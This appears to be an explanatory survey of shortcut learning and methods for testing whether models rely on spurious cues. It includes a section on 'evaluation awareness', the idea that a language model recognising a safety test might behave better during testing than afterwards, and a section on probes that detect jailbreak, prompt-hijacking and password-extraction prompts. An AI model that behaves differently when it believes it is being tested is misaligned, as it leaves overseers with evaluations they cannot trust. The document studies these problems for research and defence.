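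Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchMarker* that finding the answer from the options alone isn't always a shortcut. In their example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could take a shortcut by picking the soda can because it is the only option related to drinks. Or it could notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question was probably about recycling, and answer that question, which comes close to answering the original as intended.

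To separate the two, Balepur and colleagues have a model reason from the options to an answer and then guess the question. Another language model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. They flag the item as having a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong, and they take a majority vote of three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They tested 12 benchmarks and found shortcuts in up to 21% of the questions in a single benchmark. On a sample of 271 human-labelled questions, GPT-5 as the judge agreed with the label 82% of the time. A judge that never flagged a question would have agreed 64% of the time.

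The models may have answered some of the flagged items correctly by luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two of them pick the right one about 16% of the time. Those models would probably also guess the question wrong, so the method would flag the item even though its options contained no cue. The method also relies on the question a model states after choosing its answer, and the model may have chosen for some other reason.

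Even a clear positive result shows only what a model can do without the question. A student who can often guess from the options may still read the question when it is available. To find out how a model answers when it has the question, the experimenter has to keep the core feature and change the cue.

### Hiding or changing the cue

Testing for a suspected cue is easiest when the experimenter planted it. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify short texts as positive or negative. In some of the training data, negative texts were all in capitals and positive texts were all in lower case. Singh then tested the models on texts that had ordinary capitalisation but kept every word that expressed an opinion.

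Llama got 93.2% of the ordinary texts right when the training data contained no such cue, but only 49.0% when 99% of the training texts had it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. Llama did worse on ordinary texts than on texts with the cue, by 14 points when 90% of the training texts had the cue, 18 points at 95%, and 51 points at 99%. When the cue was instead the label "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:" before each text, Gemma still got 84.2% of the ordinary texts right.

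Singh could compare models trained with and without the cue, so there is little doubt that the cue caused the drop. Someone testing a commercial model can't do this, and often doesn't know which cue to suspect. Clarke and colleagues dealt with the second problem by removing each token from a question in turn. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model processes as units. They ran each question 100 times on GPT-5.2, then 100 more times for each token, with only that token removed. The questions were what CLadder calls "marginal" questions, which ask about overall probabilities.

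GPT-5.2 answered one of these questions correctly every time. When the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", it almost never answered correctly. On a nearly identical question about different things, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of many tokens raised this to nearly 100%. The effects of removing tokens also varied greatly between other questions of the same type.

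The same calculation answers both questions, and "hard" plays no part in it, so the results show that GPT-5.2 wasn't reliably doing that calculation. Clarke and colleagues conclude that it was exploiting superficial patterns, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Nobody has shown that "hard" is associated with one answer in CLadder's data, and a model that makes a rough estimate instead of working the answer out might also switch from "yes" to "no" after a trivial change. The experiment also tested GPT-5.2 only without reasoning. In that mode it got 75% of the marginal questions right, compared with 99% with reasoning.

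Hiding the cue can give misleading results whether or not accuracy drops. A drop may occur because the edit made the input strange, for example by leaving the fragment "-working" in a question. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may be relying on another cue that the edit left in place, which is why some experimenters change several cues at once.

### Making the cue and the core feature disagree

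In a *crossed test*, the cue and the core feature vary independently. With two possible answers, this gives four combinations. The cue and the core feature point to the same answer in two of them and conflict in the other two. The conflicting items are the most informative because a model can't follow both. If it follows the cue, it gives the specific wrong answer that the cue predicts.

As a simplified example, suppose a model uses the core feature on 60% of items, follows the cue on 30% and guesses on the other 10%, getting half of those right. When the cue and the core feature agree, the model scores 60 + 30 + 5 = 95%. If the experimenter removes the cue, the model has to guess on the items where it would have followed it, and scores 60 + 15 + 5 = 80%. If the experimenter reverses the cue so that it conflicts with the core feature, the model scores 60 + 5 = 65%. Removing the cue lowers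 accuracy by 15 points, while reversing it lowers accuracy by 30, the full share of items on which the model follows the cue.

The *shortcut rate* is the share of conflicting items on which the model gives the cue's answer. In this example it is 35%: the model follows the cue on 30% of the items and guesses the cue's answer by chance on another 5%. When there are only two possible answers, the shortcut rate and the accuracy on conflicting items add up to 100%, and a model that only guesses has a shortcut rate of 50%. When there are more, the model can also give wrong answers that don't match the cue, so both numbers are worth reporting.

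The best-known crossed test for language models is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. They suspected that models doing natural language inference accepted any hypothesis whose words all appeared in the premise. "The judge thanked the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't imply it. This rule gives the right answer on half the items in HANS. Models that had done well on the standard test, including BERT, did very badly on the other half.

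Many crossed tests report a single average, which understates the cue's effect. Singh trained Llama on inference data in which shared words pointed to the right answer 99% of the time. It then scored 95.8% on test items where the cue was right and 81.1% on a balanced set, where the cue was right for half the items. If Llama also scored 95.8% on that half, it must have scored about 66% on the other half.

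#### Shortcut rates in robot models

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, ran crossed tests on models that control robots using camera images and a written instruction. In one simulated experiment, the models learned two tasks that involved picking up a bowl from different places. The training data always showed each task from its own camera angle, so a model could tell which task to do from the angle and ignore the instruction. The researchers then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. They counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl location than to the right one when it first closed.

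The table gives the results for the largest difference in camera angle, averaged over three training runs. The last column is the remainder after subtracting successes and shortcuts.

| Model | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed pairing | Shortcut rate | Other failures, crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
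| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |

The first three models went to the wrong place on almost every trial, and it was the place that matched the camera angle. This is strong evidence that they were following the camera angle, because their errors would have been more varied if the new pairings had only confused them.

SmolVLA never followed the camera angle, but it succeeded in only 10% of the crossed trials, so the new combination of instruction and view disrupted it in some other way. Both rates are needed to see this. A reader with only the shortcut rate would conclude that SmolVLA had learned to follow instructions, and one with only the success rate might conclude that it had learned the same shortcut as π0.

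All these models learned from the same demonstrations, so the training data alone don't determine whether a model takes a shortcut. Shortcut use also varies by chance between training runs. SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate of 45% is the average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points, so testing a model from one run may be a poor way to predict how a model from another will behave.

Gerigk and colleagues also used a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. When only the cup's colour was correlated with the side during training, SmolVLA-V1 followed the colour in 7 of 40 crossed trials (17.5%). When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with the side, the shortcut rate was 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run. With 40 trials, an observed shortcut rate of zero would still be compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%.

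#### Shape and texture in images

Vision researchers make crossed tests by combining the shape of one object with the surface of another. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes such images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always identified the object by its shape. Networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had a "texture bias" of 57% to 83%, depending on their design.

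Texture bias and the shortcut rate are different measures. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, five leading networks were shown images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. They identified the images by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so the shortcut rate is 27% if texture is the cue. The paper gives a texture bias of 44%, which is about what one gets by dividing the texture answers by all the answers that matched either shape or texture. That calculation leaves out the other 38% of trials, in which the networks recognised neither object.

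The people in that experiment were told to go by shape or by texture, and were right 87% and 56% of the time, respectively. The networks had no such instructions, so the test compared how well people could use each cue with how often the networks tended to use it. The paper argues that the lack of instructions can't explain the whole gap in recognising shapes, because the networks' answers matched either the shape or the texture only about 61% of the time.

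It is also debatable whether texture counts as a cue here. In ordinary photographs, an elephant's skin is good evidence of an elephant, and a picture of a cat with that skin has no obviously right label. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that good vision systems should combine texture and shape, and that forcing them to choose between the two is artificial. Its test uses pairs of images that arrange the same pieces into different objects, so a network can't get both right from the pieces alone. As a check, the researchers tested a network that responds only to small patches of an image, and it scored no better than chance.

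This test changes the core feature and keeps the cues the same, so it covers the half of the criterion for skill that most tests leave out.

A network that prefers texture might still be able to use shape when it has nothing else. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues examined this in a September 2026 paper in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report on the paper, they compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes with no detail inside. Others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the image with many small copies of an object, which kept the object's details but destroyed its usual outline.

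None of the networks fully matched the human pattern across all the versions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was left. This broadly agrees with *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), which concluded that networks can pick up short stretches of an outline but are not sensitive to how these fit together. The 2026 result covers far more networks but supports a weaker claim, because a network can do worse than people on silhouettes and still be able to use shape.

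Silhouettes are also rare in photographs, whereas people have seen many shadows and drawings, so some of the difference may come from unfamiliarity. The images filled with small copies are a useful comparison because they are also unfamiliar but still contain the details. A network that does well on those but badly on silhouettes probably has trouble with shape in particular.

### Recognising a test or recognising its format

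A crossed test can also show that researchers have misunderstood what their own tool measures. Some language models can tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from a real user, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than afterwards. Several groups have looked for this ability by training linear probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. The probes are very accurate, but they could be detecting format. Benchmark questions usually have a rigid format, such as a question followed by four lettered options, and user prompts usually don't.

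Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design. One factor was where the prompt came from (a test or a user), and the other was its format (benchmark or casual). This gave four sets of prompts:

- **Test, benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three common benchmarks.
- **Test, casual format:** the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models follow conversations.
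- **User, casual format:** the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with an AI assistant.
- **User, benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained two probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of each prompt. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. The "paired" probe was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as coming from a test.

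| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User, casual format | User | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User, benchmark format | User | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was nearly perfect on the kinds of prompts it had trained on. On the two crossed sets, it classified prompts by their format almost every time. It labelled 94.5% of the rewritten user messages as tests, but none of the casual test prompts. The results were almost the same at the other layers Devbunova examined. High accuracy from a probe of this kind is therefore no evidence that the model recognises tests.

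The table doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that paired training let the probe learn the real difference between tests and use. Devbunova trained the paired probe on examples from all four sets and tested it on other examples from the same sets. The probe could have scored just as well by learning what MuTual dialogues look like and how DeepSeek-V3 writes, without learning what distinguishes tests in general. This is a common problem with i.i.d. test data, and a stronger check would use new sources for each of the four combinations.

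Another of Devbunova's results suggests that the paired probe learned something narrower. AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse, but most of the prompts read like something a user might type. Both probes classified all 920 prompts as coming from a user.

The study covers one fairly small model and only linear probes. Devbunova doesn't claim that Llama lacks evaluation awareness, and the experiment couldn't show that, because it was the probe that relied on the shortcut. Llama might represent the difference between tests and real use in a way that the standard probe didn't learn to detect, since format was enough to separate the probe's training examples.

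### Controls

Any edit that changes a cue also changes other things, most commonly length. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages, so a probe could have told many of the questions from the messages by length. Devbunova therefore selected user messages that matched the benchmark questions in length, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

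It also helps to make an irrelevant edit of about the same size and compare the effects. If removing a cue lowers accuracy by 12 points and removing an equally long irrelevant phrase lowers it by 9, only about 3 points can be due to the cue. Clarke and colleagues' token experiment includes this comparison because they removed each token in turn. In the question that GPT-5.2 usually got wrong, removing any one of many tokens corrected the answer, so someone who had tested only one of them might have mistaken it for the cue.

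As a control, Devbunova rewrote user messages in a formal academic tone without changing their structure. The standard probe classified almost none of these as tests, so neither formal language nor the rewriting itself explains the 94.5%. The control is imperfect because a multiple-choice rewrite adds four answer options, while a change of tone adds no comparable text. Adding the same amount of text in ordinary sentences would have been a closer match.

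The experimenter also needs to know how the items compare when the cue plays no part. In Singh's inference experiment, when Llama was trained without any items where shared words pointed to the right answer, it did 17 points worse on those items. Singh attributes this to the balanced test set being easier. Another possibility is that shared words always pointed to the wrong answer in this training set, so Llama learned the cue in reverse. A model trained on an even mix of the two kinds of items would be a better baseline, because the cue would not predict the answer.

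Finally, the edit must not change the correct answer. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user messages as benchmark questions, it sometimes filled in the answer too. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these additions and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the mistake had hidden much of the effect. Errors can also exaggerate an effect. MMLU-Pro, a revised version of MMLU, has extra options that a language model wrote to be wrong, which were meant to make guessing harder. Balepur and colleagues found that some of its questions now have more than one correct option, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

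Checking the answer is harder when the label isn't in the text. Devbunova labelled the rewritten messages as user prompts because that is where they came from, but users rarely send an assistant four lettered options, so someone who saw only the rewritten version could reasonably call it a test question. Researchers can have people label the edited items without seeing the originals, then drop any item whose new label differs from the intended answer. This check matters even more if developers later use the pairs for consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way to both versions, because a mislabelled pair would teach the model to ignore a difference that should change its answer.

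## Why a model that uses several cues can pass single-cue tests

A model that relies on several cues may still answer correctly when a crossed test reverses only one of them, because the other cues still point to the correct answer and together outweigh the reversed one. A model that does not use the core feature can therefore pass a separate test for every cue it relies on.

### How saliences add up

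Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a rule for when this happens in a simple kind of model. Each input has a core feature and k cues, and each of these points to one of two possible answers. The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. Each feature therefore contributes a fixed amount towards the answer it points to. Alavi calls this amount the feature's *salience*, written s_c for the core feature and s_1, ..., s_k for the cues. When the core feature points to the right answer,

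margin = s_c + (saliences of the cues that agree with the right answer) − (saliences of the cues that disagree)

The model answers correctly when the margin is above zero.

A feature's salience depends on the training data. With unlimited data and the logistic loss, a feature that agrees with the label on a fraction u of training examples gets a salience of ln(u/(1 − u)). This is about 2.9 for a feature that agrees 95% of the time, 1 for 73% and 0 for 50%. The core feature's salience is finite too, because in this model it can point to the wrong label on some training examples, as when a cat looks like a dog.

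If every feature agrees with the label on every training example, the formula gives infinity for all of them. Gradient descent then slowly approaches a solution in which a feature's salience is proportional to the square of its size in the input. A strong patch of colour therefore outweighs a faint one, even if both predict the label perfectly.

The rule is exact only for linear models whose features are independent among examples with the same label. For real networks, it is at best an approximation.

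Suppose the core feature has a salience of 0.1 and each of three cues has a salience of 1. On an ordinary input, these add up to a margin of 3.1. Reversing any one cue leaves 0.1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.1, so the model passes all three single-cue tests. Reversing two leaves 0.1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.9, and the model fails. Hiding two cues instead of reversing them would leave 1.1, so the model would pass that test too.

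### The Whac-a-Mole effect

Training a model to ignore one cue can make it fail a test that it used to pass. Developers can *neutralise* a cue by randomising it in the training inputs, for example by pasting objects onto random backgrounds. In Alavi's model, neutralising a cue in every training input reduces its salience to zero.

In this example, the core feature has a salience of 1, cue A has 0.8 and cue B has 1.5. The table shows the margin before and after neutralising one of the cues.

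| Test input | Before | A neutralised | B neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the right answer | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Only A reversed | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Only B reversed | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Both reversed | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

At first the model passes the test for B because A and the core feature together outweigh B. Once A is neutral, B outweighs the core feature and the model fails. It fails because it has lost the accidental support of A, not because it relies more on B, whose salience is unchanged. In general, neutralising a cue makes the model stop answering an input correctly when the cue agreed with the right answer and the margin was no larger than that cue's salience.

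Neutralising B first would have fixed every case in the table. The model is right on every combination once the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues put together, so starting with the most salient cue takes the least work.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, first reported this effect and named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They built UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Two cues each agree with the label in 95% of the training images: the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

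An ordinary network was right on 97.6% of images like those in its training data. Its accuracy dropped by 14.6 points when only the background conflicted with the car, 11.3 points when only the object did, and 68.5 points when both did. The researchers then retrained with GroupDRO, one of several methods that use labels for the cues, and gave it labels for the background only. The drop shrank to 4.2 points when only the background conflicted, but grew to 26.9 points when only the object did. When both conflicted, the drop was still 56.5 points.

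The same pattern appears in the table above when A becomes neutral. But GroupDRO doesn't edit the inputs, so the loss of support may not be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues also looked for the effect in ImageNet, where the evidence is weaker. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the test images lowered a standard network's overall accuracy from 76% to 49%, but raised its accuracy on cartons, by 30 points in one version of the network. Retraining that version on images with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture, increased the gain to 36 points. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 carton images, so the six-point difference is only three images.

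#### Why worst-group accuracy doesn't fall

In Alavi's model, worst-group accuracy never falls as developers neutralise more cues, although accuracy on particular groups can. The lowest margin always occurs when every remaining cue points to the wrong answer, and it equals s_c minus the saliences of all those cues. Neutralising any one of them therefore raises the lowest margin.

In the example, neutralising A raises the lowest margin from −1.3 to −0.5. The model still gets that group wrong, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero.

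This guarantee holds only if the tests include every combination of cues. A tester who ran only the two single-cue tests would see the lowest margin fall from 0.3 to −0.5 and conclude that the training had made the model worse. Worst-group accuracy alone would not show that the model now fails when only B is misleading.

That failure may matter more in practice. In the UrbanCars training set, exactly one cue conflicts with the label in 9.5% of images, and both conflict with it in only 0.25%. For this reason, Li and colleagues report separate gaps for each cue and for both together.

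### Testing the rule on image models

Alavi first checked the rule by fitting linear models to simulated data. With 100,000 training examples, the rule was wrong for 0.39% of the 7,680 groups tested, all of them close to a tie. Accuracy fell in 98.4% of the cases where neutralising a cue should have lowered it. When only half of the training inputs were edited, accuracy fell in just 35% of such cases, because the cue kept some of its salience.

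The next test used a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Alavi added four cues to the images: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network was right on 99.2% of new images made the same way, and when Alavi reversed a single cue, its accuracy mostly stayed at 93% or higher. But when Alavi replaced each cat with a dog and each dog with a cat, leaving the cues in place, the network's answer followed the new animal in 0.0% of cases, so it had passed the single-cue tests without using the animal.

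Neutralising all four cues raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 70.9%. With only three neutralised, it was still below 3%, or 22% if the remaining cue was the tint. Where the rule predicted a Whac-a-Mole drop, accuracy fell by 33 points on average.

Neutralising another cue was predicted to make no difference in groups where every reversed cue was already neutral, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came when the last cue became neutral. The network could not recognise the animal in some images, and the cues had been supplying the right answer for them. A fall in accuracy on such images can therefore result from losing a cue, without any change in the network's ability to recognise the animal.

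The results are similar with larger photographs and networks pretrained on ImageNet. In Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Alavi made a version with a watermark as a second cue, and also repeated the UrbanCars experiment. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks. Cue 1 is the background in both datasets. Cue 2 is the watermark for the birds and the object for the cars.

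| Images | As in training | Cue 1 reversed | Cue 2 reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks, Alavi | 98.9% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| UrbanCars, Alavi | 98.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% |
| UrbanCars, Li and colleagues | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |

For the birds, neutralising the background lowered accuracy with a reversed watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy with a reversed background from 91.9% to 86.2%. A tester who saw only the two single-cue results would miss these drops and might reasonably conclude that the network was fairly robust. Worst-group accuracy rose when either cue was neutralised, and reached 98.2% when both were.

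The rule predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. With the average saliences that Alavi measured in the bird network, the core feature outweighs both cues together, so the rule predicts that the network will never fail. The actual failures come from images on which the bird is harder to recognise than average or the cues have a stronger effect.

### Finding and neutralising cues with PEEL

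Alavi turned the theory into a procedure called PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn), which looks for cues and neutralises them without needing labels for the cues in the training data. One round works as follows:

1. Propose kinds of edit that should leave the right answer unchanged, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each edit to a set of images, and use an automatic check to reject edits that seem to change the right answer.
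3. Measure how far each kind of edit moves the model's score, and keep those that move it more than irrelevant edits, such as mirroring the image.
4. Inspect 50 of the accepted edits of each remaining kind, and drop any kind that changes the right answer too often.
5. Retrain the model on images with the remaining edits and their original labels.

The rounds continue until no new edit passes steps 3 and 4.

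Step 3 measures the change in the score because the answer may not change. Alavi showed this with eight cues in the cat and dog images, where randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the network's answers. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no cues in three of five training runs, while the version that measured scores found all eight in every run.

Single-cue tests can therefore reveal that a model uses many cues if the tester records the margin as well as the answer. In the four-cue experiment, Alavi measured how much each cue moved the score on each image and added up the effects. The sums predicted, to within one percentage point on average, the network's accuracy when several cues were reversed. A tester who sees only a model's answers can't measure these effects directly. Even when a cue changes the score, it may never change the answer, because the core feature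 may outweigh it.

PEEL worked well when Alavi could edit the images exactly, which was possible because they were composites. A second version, MD-PEEL, uses language and vision models to propose cues by comparing images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it confidently gets right. The last column of the table gives the results when an image generator also had to make the edits. All the figures are worst-group accuracies.

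| Images | Ordinary training | PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with watermarks | 66.5% | 98.2% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |

Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from edits that had no effect. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic check changed the type of background. The image generator could not reliably add or remove watermarks either. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender, MD-PEEL did slightly worse than ordinary training (42.8% versus 44.8%).

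MD-PEEL also missed the important cue in a language task. Alavi trained BERT on natural language inference and tested it on HANS, the crossed test for reliance on shared words. The cues MD-PEEL proposed included complex sentences and emotive language, but never shared words. MD-PEEL raised BERT's HANS score from 59.0% to 62.8%. Training on all twelve available kinds of rewriting, without searching for cues, raised it to 64.7%.

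Edits can also cause problems when they change the right answer but not the label. If an edit replaces a waterbird with a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird", and the watermark still agrees with that label, the network learns to rely on the watermark over the bird. Making 5% of the edits wrong in this way cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4% when only the background was neutral, but only from 98.2% to 96.8% when both the background and the watermark were neutral.

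In the linear model, the largest tolerable share of wrong edits is (p − σ(R))/(2p − 1), where p is how often the core feature agrees with the label, R is the total salience of the remaining cues, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^−R). With p = 95%, the model tolerates about 8% wrong edits if R is 2, and about 24% if R is 1. The bird network tolerated a smaller share than the formula predicted, which Alavi attributes to the small share of waterbirds in the data. A corrected formula fits better, but Alavi derived it after seeing the results.

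### The cost of testing every combination

If each of k cues can agree or conflict with the right answer, there are 2^k combinations to test, which is 16 for four cues, 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty. With 100 items for each combination, a test of twenty cues would need over 100 million items. Ordinary data seldom contain the most revealing combinations. In the four-cue experiment, there were only 8,000 training images, and all four cues would conflict with the label in about one image in 160,000.

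Testing every pair of cues would require far fewer tests than trying every combination, but it isn't always enough. For example, if the core feature contributes 0.1 to a model's margin and seven cues contribute 1 each, the margin is still 1.1 when three cues are reversed. The model fails only when at least four are reversed.

Error rates from single-cue tests don't set an upper limit on the combined error either. One of Alavi's simulated models made errors on 8.5% of ordinary inputs. Reversing one cue changed 24% of its answers, and reversing another changed 19.5%. The three figures add up to 52%, but the model was wrong on every input when both cues were reversed and the core feature was left intact.

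If saliences simply add up, the tester can test the worst case by reversing all the known cues together. Changing the core feature and keeping everything else the same is even better, because the right answer changes and every cue that supported the old answer now conflicts with the new one, including cues that nobody has thought of. Alavi's test of swapping the cat for a dog worked this way.

Such a swap is easy in a composite image but harder in text, where the same words may carry both the core feature and the cues. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts at once, notes that even a single token may contain information from more than one shortcut.

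Cues may also interact in ways the additive rule leaves out. For example, a language model might follow a suggested answer only when the question has a particular layout. A test that reverses the suggestion and also changes the layout would then miss the problem. *MiMu* suggests that adding a weak shortcut to a strong one may make a model rely less on the strong one, and says the effects of such interactions are unknown.

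*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes many types of cue that affect language models when they learn a task from examples in the prompt, including particular words, the position of the answer and writing style. It lists how these cues influence one another as an open problem. Such interactions may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted or rejected 2+5=7 depending on the wording. Adding up the effects of cues worked well in Alavi's experiments, but those used image networks with planted cues that were independent by design, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

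### Why training data can't identify the cues

The training data don't contain enough information to identify the cues. The star-and-moon pictures, for example, would have been the same if the task had been to classify by position, with shape as the cue.

When shape and position conflict in every test input, any answer is right for one task and wrong for the other, so a model's accuracies on the two tasks add up to 100%. A model that scores 90% if shape is the core feature would score 10% if position is. Alavi proves this for any classifier, and more training data of the same kind would not change this.

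The feature that agrees with the label more often in the data is not necessarily the core feature. In the four-cue experiment, each cue agreed with the label 95% of the time, while a network that had to rely on the animal could reach only about 73% accuracy. A procedure that kept the most reliable features would have kept the cues.

The missing information has to come from outside the data, such as from a description of the task or from edits known to be harmless. Li and colleagues also note that reducing reliance on shortcuts is impossible without some assumption from outside the data.

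PEEL also depends on this knowledge. In one run on the birds with watermarks, replacing the bird moved the network's score by about 9, replacing the background moved it by about 3, and changing the watermark moved it by about 1.5. Based on effect size alone, PEEL would have neutralised the bird first. It rejected that edit only because the inspection in step 4 used the bird's true identity.

When Alavi instead asked a language model to separate properties of the object from its surroundings, it could confuse the two. In the CelebA experiment, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the language model classified blond hair as part of the surroundings.

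A model that has been tested and retrained against a list of known cues may still rely on cues outside that list. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, points out that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids the listed cues, not that it uses features relevant to the task. Removing the known cues can also lead a model to rely on unidentified ones.

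## Testing on types of cue left out of training

Researchers can check whether a model has learned more than a collection of triggers by training it on some cue types and testing it on others. A *cue type* is a family of cues that share a form, such as a suggested answer, a layout or a phrase, and a *held-out cue type* is one left out of training. If the model has learned the skill, it should improve on the held-out types too, because the core feature is the same in all of them. A model that has only learned a trigger for each type in its training has none for the held-out types, so it should do about as well on them as before training.

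The comparison must include the model's score on the held-out items before training. Suppose a trained model gets 75% of these items right on a task where guessing gives 50%. If it scored 50% before training, it learned something that carries over to new types of cue. If it already scored 74%, it learned almost nothing that carries over.

### New examples and new types

An ordinary test set contains new examples of the types in the training data, which is a much easier test than new types. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the difference using linear probes that detect malicious prompts from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from 17 datasets and included requests for harmful information, attempts to get around a model's safety training, instructions hidden in emails, and many harmless prompts.

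Fomin first tested the probes on new prompts from the datasets used to train them. In the second test, called leave-one-dataset-out, Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, then repeated this for every dataset. The table gives the accuracy for the six datasets that have an official test set.

| Dataset | Main contents | New prompts, known dataset | Whole dataset left out |
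|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attempts to hijack instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Role-playing attacks, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Misleading context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

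A probe trained on Enron emails wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of new ones, compared with about 17% for a probe trained without Enron emails.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

Fomin also looked for features that depended on a single dataset. He used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into many simpler features, then compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset was left out of training. One feature kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav data. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out. But removing all 14 made almost no difference to the classifier,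 because other features compensated, as they would in a model that relies on many cues. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these 14 features caused the drop.

A test that leaves out one dataset can still be too easy if a similar one stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, produce similar activations. The probes recognised 71% of these requests when Fomin left out one collection at a time, but only 45% when both were left out. For two other kinds of attack, leaving out the whole category changed the result by about one percentage point.

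### How AUROC measures a detector

Studies of detectors usually report the *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each item a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item, such as a lie, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, such as a truthful answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score negative items higher than positive ones.

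Suppose a detector gives three lies the scores 90, 70 and 40, and two truthful answers the scores 60 and 20. There are six ways to pair a lie with a truthful answer, and the lie scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

To flag lies, the detector also needs a threshold. With a threshold of 95, it would flag no lies, although its AUROC would still be 0.83. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of truthful answers it does not flag, would be 50%. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks items, while balanced accuracy also depends on whether the threshold suits the new data.

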